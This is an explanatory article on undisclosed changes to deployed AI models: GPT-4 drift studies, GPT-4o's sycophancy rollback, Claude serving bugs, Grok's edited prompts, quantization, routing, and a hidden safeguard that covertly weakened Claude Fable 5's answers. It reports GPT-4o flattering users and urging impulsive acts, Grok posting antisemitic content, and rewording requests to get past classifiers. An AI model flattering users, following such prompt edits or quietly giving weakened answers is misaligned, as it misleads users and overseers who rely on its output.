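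Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 composite numbers alongside the 500 primes, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The new result confirms the critics' account of the June model, which called 98.7% of all the numbers composite (the paper misprints this total as 99.7%). It therefore got nearly all the composites right, which contributed 49.9 percentage points to its accuracy. It recognized only 12 of the 500 primes, or 2.4%, the same share as in the first test, and these added 1.2 points.

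The March score is harder to interpret. If March GPT-4 again recognized 97.6% of the primes, it must also have recognized about 70% of the composites to reach 84.0% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor found that it labeled nearly every composite number as prime. The results differ because the two teams chose their composites differently.

Chen and colleagues drew their composite numbers uniformly from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of these end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit shows that they are composite. Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out such shortcuts by using only products of two primes above 30, such as 1,517 (37 × 41). These are harder to recognize as composite because they have no small factors. Only about 5% of the composites in the range are of this kind, so a uniform sample of 500 would contain about 27 of them.

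A program that checks only the last digit, and classifies a number as composite if that digit is even or 5 and as prime otherwise, would score about 84% on the revised test. March GPT-4 got the same score. The revised test cannot distinguish a model that uses such a rule from one that can test for primes, though the matching score doesn't prove that March GPT-4 used it. The published examples fit the rule fairly well. March GPT-4 correctly rejected 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5, but it wrongly ruled out 3 as a divisor of 4,323, which is 3 × 1,441.

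Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that March GPT-4 mostly pretended to reason. For 19,997, it listed every prime it would need to try, then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any divisions. Chen and colleagues replied in effect by inspecting eight of its responses. They judged the logic mostly sound and the conclusion correct in seven, and published several transcripts in which the model wrote out the result of each division. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that showing the remainder for every possible factor would be clear evidence of reasoning, and some of these transcripts come close to that, so "pretended" is too strong as a description of every case. But the model called almost all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composite numbers prime, so it did not carry out the divisions reliably.

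Neither side disputes that the June version of GPT-4 stopped writing out its reasoning on this task. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced that result. The June version's responses averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]".

### What holds up

In the prime-number test, the March version of GPT-4 scored higher on the mix of primes and mostly easy composites, but on hard composites each version just gave its default answer. The test therefore does not show that GPT-4 lost an ability to tell primes from composites. Fortune's figure of 98% to 2% accurately describes the responses but is misleading as a measure of mathematical skill.

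The happy-number result is much stronger evidence for Chen and colleagues, because March GPT-4 could not have scored 83.6% by giving a default answer. June GPT-4 answered "one" most of the time and scored 35.2%, so the March version must have calculated many of its answers. A user who sent the same prompt after the switch lost that performance. The study does not show whether June GPT-4 could still do the calculation, because it did not try other ways of prompting the model to write out the steps. In a talk on 4 October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence of lost capability, and said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. This is plausible, since a round of fine-tuning is unlikely to have removed arithmetic from a model that reasoned at length in March.

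The critics were less convincing in their essay on how far the changes extended. They suggested that even the changes in behavior seemed specific to quirks of the evaluation, but they were responding to the first version of the paper, which had only four tasks. The tasks that Chen and colleagues added show large changes in areas unrelated to primes. For example, the fall in opinion questions answered does not depend on a choice of numbers or a strict formatting rule.

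Both sides ended up agreeing that GPT-4's behavior had changed a great deal, but the evidence for lost capability was weak. The study does not support the rumor, common in 2023, that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money, and Zaharia confirmed to the critics that the researchers were not claiming this. Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, reported that the Harvard Data Science Review published the paper in March 2024.

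Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had used GPT to build data interfaces, told Scientific American that users come to trust a certain behavior, which then changes without their knowledge. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and thought people were noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. But he thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here". OpenAI had named the snapshots and set a date for the switch, but it published no list of what would behave differently. Outsiders had to test the models to find out, and at first they mistook a change in the default answer for a loss of mathematical skill.

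### Smaller changes in a broader sample

Chen and colleagues wanted to show that large changes could occur on simple tasks, and they acknowledged that their tasks did not represent all uses of these models. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) covered more benchmarks and found mostly modest differences. It compared results obtained through the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo" in March 2023 with those that another team had obtained from ChatGPT in January. Scores changed by less than 5 points on 13 of 20 language tasks and by less than 10 on 18. Eleven scores rose and nine fell. Accuracy on a set of math questions rose from 71.4% to 78.0%, while the score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 69.2% to 58.1%, one of the two largest changes.

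These results do not conflict with the GPT-4 findings, because ChatLog covered a different model and an earlier period. Many of its tasks also required a label, such as whether a message is spam, which leaves less room for a model's behavior to change than tasks where it can vary how much reasoning it writes or whether it answers. Different teams collected the two sets of data, so some of the difference may come from how they obtained or processed the answers.

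From 5 March 2023, Tu and colleagues also sent the alias the same 1,000 questions every day, asking for explanations that a five-year-old could understand. They illustrate ChatGPT's evolution with a stiff answer from 9 March and a friendlier one from 9 April that used a metaphor. But they used the API's default sampling settings, under which two answers to the same question can differ that much on the same day. OpenAI described the June release as the first update to these models, so by its account the alias pointed to the same snapshot on both dates.

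Tu and colleagues found better evidence of change using software they trained to recognize ChatGPT's writing. They trained it on answers from before 18 January 2023 and tested it on answers from March to June. Its accuracy fell on the newer text, and it missed 7.6% of ChatGPT's answers. When they added ten features of the writing that had stayed stable, such as aspects of vocabulary or sentence structure, it missed only 2.2%. ChatGPT's style had changed enough to make the detector less accurate, even though most of the benchmark scores had moved only a few points.

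## Changes to chat products and serving systems under an unchanged name

Chen and colleagues could compare two versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI kept both available. When a company changes a chat product or its serving software, the old configuration usually disappears, so outsiders have nothing to compare the new one with. Most of what outsiders know about such changes comes from accounts that companies published after something went wrong. The best-documented cases are from 2025 and involve ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok.

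### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI retrained GPT-4o several times without renaming it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after it reached ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI told users little about some updates to its models. The entry for GPT-4o mini on 5 November 2024 in its *Model Release Notes* gives only the date and the groups of users who received the new version. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how GPT-4o's answers had changed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. A release note may therefore be vague because the company doesn't know exactly how the model's behavior changed.

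OpenAI began rolling out the update that caused trouble on 24 April 2025, and it reached all ChatGPT users the next day. OpenAI's release notes for 25 April mentioned better memory handling and problem-solving in science and math, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Chief executive Sam Altman posted that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI published no new benchmark results and did not yet offer the update through the API.

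The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which was a safety concern because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday, Altman acknowledged that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", the technology site BGR reported.

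That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Within six days, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a corrective prompt, and the old weights again. Anyone who collected ChatGPT answers that week would have to sort them by day, and sometimes by account type, to know which model produced them.

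OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to favor high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy.

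In OpenAI's tests before the release, the benchmarks looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such a trial is a poor way to catch flattery, because people may like being flattered. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

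OpenAI posted a note about this update on the day the rollout finished, so the update was not strictly silent. But a user who read it would have expected better answers about science and had no reason to look for flattery. OpenAI conceded that its notes had lacked detail and that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effects to be subtle.

### What OpenAI has announced since

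On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to tell users about changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain the known limitations of each update. Ten days later it announced a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions, meant to make the model call the image generator when a user asked for a picture.

OpenAI was slower to disclose the next change to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. On 6 June it announced that it was withdrawing an o4-mini snapshot after its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. The release notes have no entry for that deployment, so people who relied on them learned about the snapshot only when OpenAI removed it.

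A longer delay followed in 2026. Users can choose how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. On 10 January OpenAI reduced the thinking time for the Light and Standard settings, saying that users preferred faster responses. By mistake it also reduced the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more thorough reasoning. OpenAI restored Extended 25 days later, on 4 February, and its release notes first mention the January reductions in that day's entry.

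Some recent notes are much more useful. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI announced a change to the system prompt meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. In March it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", a change that any user could check. But its notes of 10 February on GPT-5.2 Instant and of 3 March on GPT-5.3 Instant list improvements but no limitations. OpenAI describes limitations in some entries, such as one on its voice mode in June 2025, though it has kept its promise to do so less consistently than its promise to announce updates.

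### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

The April update replaced the model's weights, as model updates normally do. In August 2025, by contrast, several Claude models gave worse answers because of faults in the software that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. Anthropic had not announced the changes that caused these bugs, so the changes fit the definition of a silent update, although the company did not intend to change the quality of Claude's answers.

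The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing a version of the model with a context window of a million tokens, the most text it could take in at once. From 5 August, about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for this version, which gave worse answers for reasons Anthropic does not explain. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among servers made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

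About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. A low error rate can affect that many people because each sends many messages. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted and each was routed separately, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one error. But the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The misrouted share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on all three platforms on 18 September.

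The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. It did not affect Amazon's or Google's platforms.

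The third bug has a longer history. Before choosing a token, Claude's sampling code ranks the candidates and discards the least likely ones, typically keeping enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Because the model is too large for one chip, the code has to combine rankings from many chips. In December 2024 engineers found that the code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround.

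On 26 August 2025 it deployed a rewrite that fixed the disagreement and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in "approximate top-k", a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.73 and "no" 0.27, and the sampling code dropped "yes", the answer would be "no" even at temperature zero, although the weights still made "yes" more probable.

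Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints consistent with the bug. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the bug there. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved some calculations to 32-bit precision. Anthropic warned that the exact method might slightly change which unlikely tokens remain available, so a few customers might need to adjust their sampling settings.

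### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and releases changes to a small group first. None of these checks caught the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted token does not always lead to a wrong final answer.

Small routing errors are also hard to detect statistically. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 500 test questions right, and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server. About four questions would be misrouted. Even if this made the model fail all four, the score would drop by only 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of questions alone. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy tests. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, where they could catch routing errors.

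User complaints were hard to interpret as well. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The third bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

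Anthropic published its first notice the same day, according to a copy by the outage tracker IsDown, *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). The notice covered only Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and in it Anthropic attributed the problem to an update to the software that runs the models. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, put the duration at 56.5 hours and found the case notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. The models and dates in the notice match those of the second bug, which was still corrupting some of Sonnet 4's answers when the notice appeared.

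Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), published on 9 September, gave dates for the routing error and the token-selection bug. The company published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. Users do not always get a full explanation. In August 2026, Grok gave some people gibberish. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) records only that xAI called it a temporary bug and that the problem ended. The cause could be a fault like Anthropic's token-selection bug or something quite different.

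### Grok's modified prompts

The three Grok incidents of 2025 involved neither new weights nor faulty sampling. In each case the system prompt had changed.

In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed it. Babuschkin said xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, but Nolan does not say when the change took effect. Users could identify the exact line because xAI let them read the prompt, and Babuschkin took this as proof that the system was working.

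The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok's account on X began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement from the following day, which blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic and had bypassed the usual review. xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the instruction. Grok's replies attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but they are not evidence of who edited its prompt.

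After this incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised to prevent employees from changing the prompts without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The third change came less than two months later, on 7 July, when an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time added a set of old instructions to the prompt for Grok's account on X. The next day the account posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the posts that morning and disabled the account's replies 16 hours after the update went live. That evening it announced through Grok's account that it was working to remove the posts. To find the cause, xAI tested the instructions in different combinations. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI identified, including one that told Grok it was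 "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another that told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The second instruction encouraged Grok to add more hate speech to threads already full of it.

People outside xAI had several possible explanations for Grok's new behavior. On 4 July Musk had announced that Grok was significantly improved and that users should notice a difference, as CBS News reported, so the behavior could easily have looked like the result of that update. On 9 July he blamed Grok for being too compliant with users' prompts. xAI did not describe the change to the instructions until late on 11 July, in a statement quoted in NDTV's *We deeply apologise*. The company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". If that is right, a few sentences of text made the same weights behave very differently within a day.

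xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May, but this did not help users find the cause. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the published history. He recommended that xAI update its public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. A few days later xAI announced two deliberate changes and posted the details on GitHub, as Willison (2025) noted in *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*. One was meant to stop Grok from searching for xAI's or Musk's opinions when someone asked what it thought. Such disclosures are useful, but after July users had reason to doubt that the public copy was complete.

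### From change to disclosure

The table compares the time between each change and the company's first public acknowledgment of the problem. It leaves out Grok's February prompt because xAI's account doesn't include a starting time.

| Change | Kind | Took effect | Problem acknowledged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Deliberate update, unintended effect | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 days |
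| Grok and South Africa | Unauthorized edit | 14 May 2025 | 15 May | 1 day |
| o4-mini snapshot | Deliberate update, unintended effect | About 1 June 2025 | 6 June | Under 7 days |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Faulty update | 7 July 2025 | 8 July; cause given 11 July | 1 day; 4 days |
| Claude routing error | Fault | 5 August 2025 | 9 September | 35 days |
| Claude corrupted tokens | Fault | 25 August 2025 | 29 August, for Opus | 4 days |
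| Claude token-selection bug | Fault | 26 August 2025 | 9 September | 14 days |
| GPT-5.2 thinking time | Deliberate cut, partly by mistake | 10 January 2026 | 4 February | 25 days |

Companies responded within days when the change was obvious to anyone who read the answers, as with Grok's posts and GPT-4o's flattery. They took longest to respond to errors in a small share of answers and to a reduction in reasoning that users could not easily measure. The table includes only changes that a company eventually acknowledged, so it omits any that nobody noticed and can't show how often silent updates happen or how long they typically last.

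### Quantization

Many users suspect that providers switch to quantized models to save money. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding to 255 evenly spaced values (8 bits) changes a weight of 0.40 to about 0.402, while rounding to 15 values (4 bits) changes it to about 0.429. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), lower precision makes a model smaller and faster. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version can run on fewer chips.

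Rounding errors from quantization can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied, and how much that matters depends on the model. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of five models with about 7 billion weights each. Four remained fairly stable when quantized to 8 and 4 bits, but the fifth, Orca2-7B, became much worse.

The effect also depends on what a test measures. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) gives results for compressed versions of a small open model from Meta's Llama family. On school math problems, a 4-bit version scored 77.4% and a 5-bit version 79.1% when the scoring software accepted answers in any format, but 14.5% and 37.7% when it required a fixed format. As with GPT-4's code in 2023, the two versions differed mainly in how they formatted their answers.

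The damage is clearer on other tasks. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models invented software package names. The rate rose moderately at 8 bits and sharply at 4 bits. In the smallest model, with half a billion weights, it rose from 54% to 99% on one set of problems. That model was already unreliable, though, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models that companies sell.

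Quantized models sometimes score higher than the originals. In *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026), at least one quantized version of each of six models beat the original at repairing faulty programs from the HumanEval set. The best of several slightly different versions will often beat the original by luck, so this is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. Four of the quantized versions failed almost completely, producing nonsense or partial answers.

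Quantization can also make a model less consistent. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models. Such programs can reuse stored calculations from earlier text, which can change the answer to an identical request. This happened even at 16 bits, but the rate of differing answers rose by 22 percentage points at 8 bits and by another 23 at 4 bits. Near-ties between tokens became only slightly more common, which suggests that quantization mainly enlarged the numerical differences between reused and fresh calculations. The result may not hold for other software. If it does, a user testing a quantized service would see more random variation as well as different answers.

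### Do providers lower quality to save money?

These experiments show that quantization could cause the kinds of changes users complain about, but not that any company has secretly quantized a commercial model. In their official accounts of the GPT-4o, Claude and Grok incidents, the companies did not blame quantization. Some users took the mention of changes meant to improve efficiency in Anthropic's August 2025 notice as a hint of quantization, but the bugs the company later described had other causes. The only change in numerical precision that Anthropic documented was an increase from 16 to 32 bits for some calculations, which slightly reduced efficiency.

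Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load" and blamed the complaints on bugs alone. In a status notice the same month, it made a broader denial, saying it does not intentionally degrade quality because of "demand or other factors". That is hard to reconcile with the hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5, which it released in 2026.

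Outsiders can't verify the denial about demand, but the details in the postmortem support it. The second bug, for example, affected particular models on one type of chip, whereas a policy of saving computing power at busy times would probably have lowered quality whenever traffic was high. Still, users who suspected cost-cutting were partly right about the source of the problems. Both token bugs involved methods for making the software run faster, and a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error much worse.

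OpenAI's reductions in thinking time are a clearer case of a company deliberately using less computation per answer under the same model name. OpenAI said it made the reductions because users prefer faster answers, and it did not mention cost. It also wrote that it will keep adjusting these defaults periodically, so someone who uses the Standard setting cannot assume that the model will reason for as long next month.

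## Requests answered by another model or deliberately weakened

OpenAI's cut in thinking time affected everyone who used the same setting. A provider can also treat two simultaneous requests to the same model name differently, depending on their content, the account that sent them or how much that account has already used. Sometimes a router picks a model for each message, or a classifier flags a request and a different model answers it (a fallback). A provider can also let the requested model answer but weaken it for that request without telling the user, as Anthropic did for a few days in June 2026.

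Conditional changes like these are harder to find than an ordinary update because users whose requests never meet the condition see no change. Affected users may have no earlier answers to compare, since the condition can apply from the day a model comes out.

### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. The router chooses based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model takes over. Fortune (2025) lists five variants and reports that Altman promoted the router as a replacement for the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing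 mess".

The router made ChatGPT simpler to use but harder to test. Adding a phrase to a prompt can change which model answers it. A tester who sends a long series of prompts may reach the usage limit partway through and get the remaining answers from a mini model. OpenAI also trains the router continuously, using signals such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer. A prompt that went to the reasoning model in August could therefore go to the fast model in October, even if neither model's weights changed.

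In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would start routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models. According to a passage quoted by Reece (2025), who welcomed the change, this would happen when, for example, a conversation showed signs of acute distress, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI considered its reasoning models' answers safer and more consistent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*.

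OpenAI began testing the system later that month, and some users reacted strongly to changes in GPT-4o's answers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, that ChatGPT could temporarily switch in the middle of a conversation to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive subjects. It decided whether to switch separately for each message. Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", but he did not mention any automatic notice. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reported that the model could change without the user noticing.

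Asking ChatGPT which model is active is unreliable when the model can change with every message. Suppose someone writes about a death in the family, gets an unusual reply and then asks which model is active. The router may send this neutral question back to the default model, so the answer could be correct for the current message but not for the unusual reply. Users also have to suspect a switch before they would think to ask.

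OpenAI had a reasonable case for the routing, since people in distress may benefit from a more careful model than the one they chose, but that doesn't justify leaving the rerouted replies unlabeled.

### Visible fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic labeled replies from another model when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but has additional safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that classifiers would look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, would answer the flagged requests, and Anthropic would tell users each time. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would flag some harmless requests, and reported that they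 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

How users learn about a fallback depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the apps switch to Opus automatically and show the user which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but if the developer has set up a fallback, the response shows that it occurred. Anthropic's API documentation lists categories for these reasons, such as "cyber" and "frontier_llm", but the category is empty when a refusal fits none of them.

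Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers from different models. The response can also depend on the user's account, because Anthropic planned at launch to give selected researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

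Anthropic's benchmark results show how much a fallback can lower a model's scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier intervened and Opus finished the task. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 in the remaining trials, the trials Opus finished scored about 18 points lower than they would have without the fallback (3.7 ÷ 0.209). On SWE-bench Pro, which tests software engineering, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored almost the same, 80.3% and 80%. The effect therefore depends heavily on the subject, and someone who tests Fable 5 on the wrong subject would miss it.

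Because these fallbacks are visible, testers can account for them. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's testing software, Inspect, can retry a declined request on another Claude model and record which model produced each answer. This works only through Anthropic's API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the fallback setting.

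### The hidden safeguard

The launch announcement listed three kinds of flagged requests, but Anthropic described a fourth in the 319-page system card. This kind covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing its instructions or adjusting the model as it ran. Users would not be able to see when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

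According to passages of the card quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic imposed the restriction because Claude might speed up other developers, who could build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also stop people willing to break the terms.

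Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the system card, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had affected a particular answer. The launch announcement was misleading. In it, Anthropic promised to inform users whenever a request fell back to Opus. The promise was accurate because the hidden safeguard did not involve a fallback, but a customer who read only the announcement would reasonably have concluded that all the new restrictions were visible.

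Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that criticism began within hours. It came from both open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic was within its rights to restrict biology and cybersecurity openly. But he said he could no longer trust Fable 5 in his own field and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible downgrade for AI research too.

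Anthropic reversed the policy by 11 June. Its developer account on X announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week. The company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a post by ClaudeDevs, includes the full statement. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visible safeguard but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

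Anthropic also revised the system card. The changelog records the replacement, and a later section mentions that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". But the original description is gone, so readers have to rely on quotations such as Willison's for the details. The identifier "claude-fable-5" stayed the same because Anthropic's promise about model identifiers allows it to change classifiers.

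### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one. If a notice appears whenever a classifier flags a request, an attacker can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. A visible safeguard that can withstand this takes time to build. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could cover a narrower range of requests, which allowed it to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. It warned that the visible version would be easier to work around and would therefore flag more harmless requests while Anthropic improved the classifiers.

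The tradeoff is real, but hiding the safeguard also keeps honest users from knowing when an answer has been weakened. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to make a training run more efficient, and the new code makes the run slower. The researcher's idea may have been bad, the model may have made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic may have weakened the answer. The researcher can't tell which from the failed experiment, and may give up on a good idea. With a notice, the researcher could discard the answer and ask another model. In a reply to the statement, one developer said the silent safeguard had made it impossible to know whether evaluation results were comparable, but that testers could now filter them by the model that served each prompt.

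Users also couldn't check Anthropic's claim about false positives or report mistakes, because they didn't know when a classifier had flagged their requests. Once the safeguard was visible, Anthropic asked users to report wrongly flagged requests and said it would use the reports to tune its classifiers.

Anthropic could have released Fable 5 quickly without a hidden safeguard. For biology and chemistry, it had accepted a crude but visible classifier that sent most requests to Opus, and it could have done the same for AI development. It made that change within days of the criticism, which suggests that the delay would have been short. The critics had the better argument, but with the visible safeguard, more people lose access to Fable 5 for harmless work.

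### What Fable does now

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Requests about frontier model development still trigger a fallback in both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says this is meant to be visible. The company calls the affected tasks "narrow" and gives examples such as distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design and low-level software for certain unusual chips.

However, the substitute model has changed since June. Anthropic designed the fallback in its apps to use the most recent Opus model, so it works like an alias. In June, Opus 4.8 answered flagged biology questions sent to Fable 5. Opus 5 now answers them, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also updated its biology classifier on 6 August in its own apps and API, and the update was to reach other companies' clouds later. Until it did, Fable 5 could answer a biology question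 on one cloud and decline the same question on another. Anyone comparing results from June and September therefore needs to know which model answered and which platform the request went through.

Fallbacks can also affect safety results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a simulated test of the model's behavior with the classifiers and fallbacks switched on. The results were slightly worse on several measures because some of the substitute models behaved less well than Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic notes that a substitute is also less capable of helping someone do harm, so the worse results do not necessarily mean that the service is more dangerous. Still, a test of the weights alone does not fully show how the service behaves for customers.

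### The chance of triggering a rare intervention

An outsider who wanted to check for another hidden safeguard would first have to trigger it. If a safeguard affects a share p of all requests and a tester sends n separate requests that resemble ordinary traffic, the chance of triggering it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For Fable 5's hidden safeguard, p was about 0.0003. A tester who sent 1,000 requests would have had a 26% chance of triggering it at least once. With 10,000 requests, the chance would have been 95%.

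Most testers' requests do not resemble ordinary traffic, though, and Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in a few organizations. If these organizations sent 0.1% of all requests and accounted for every intervention, 30% of their requests would have been affected. Ten requests like theirs would have had a 97% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, while a tester could have sent 10,000 general questions without triggering it.

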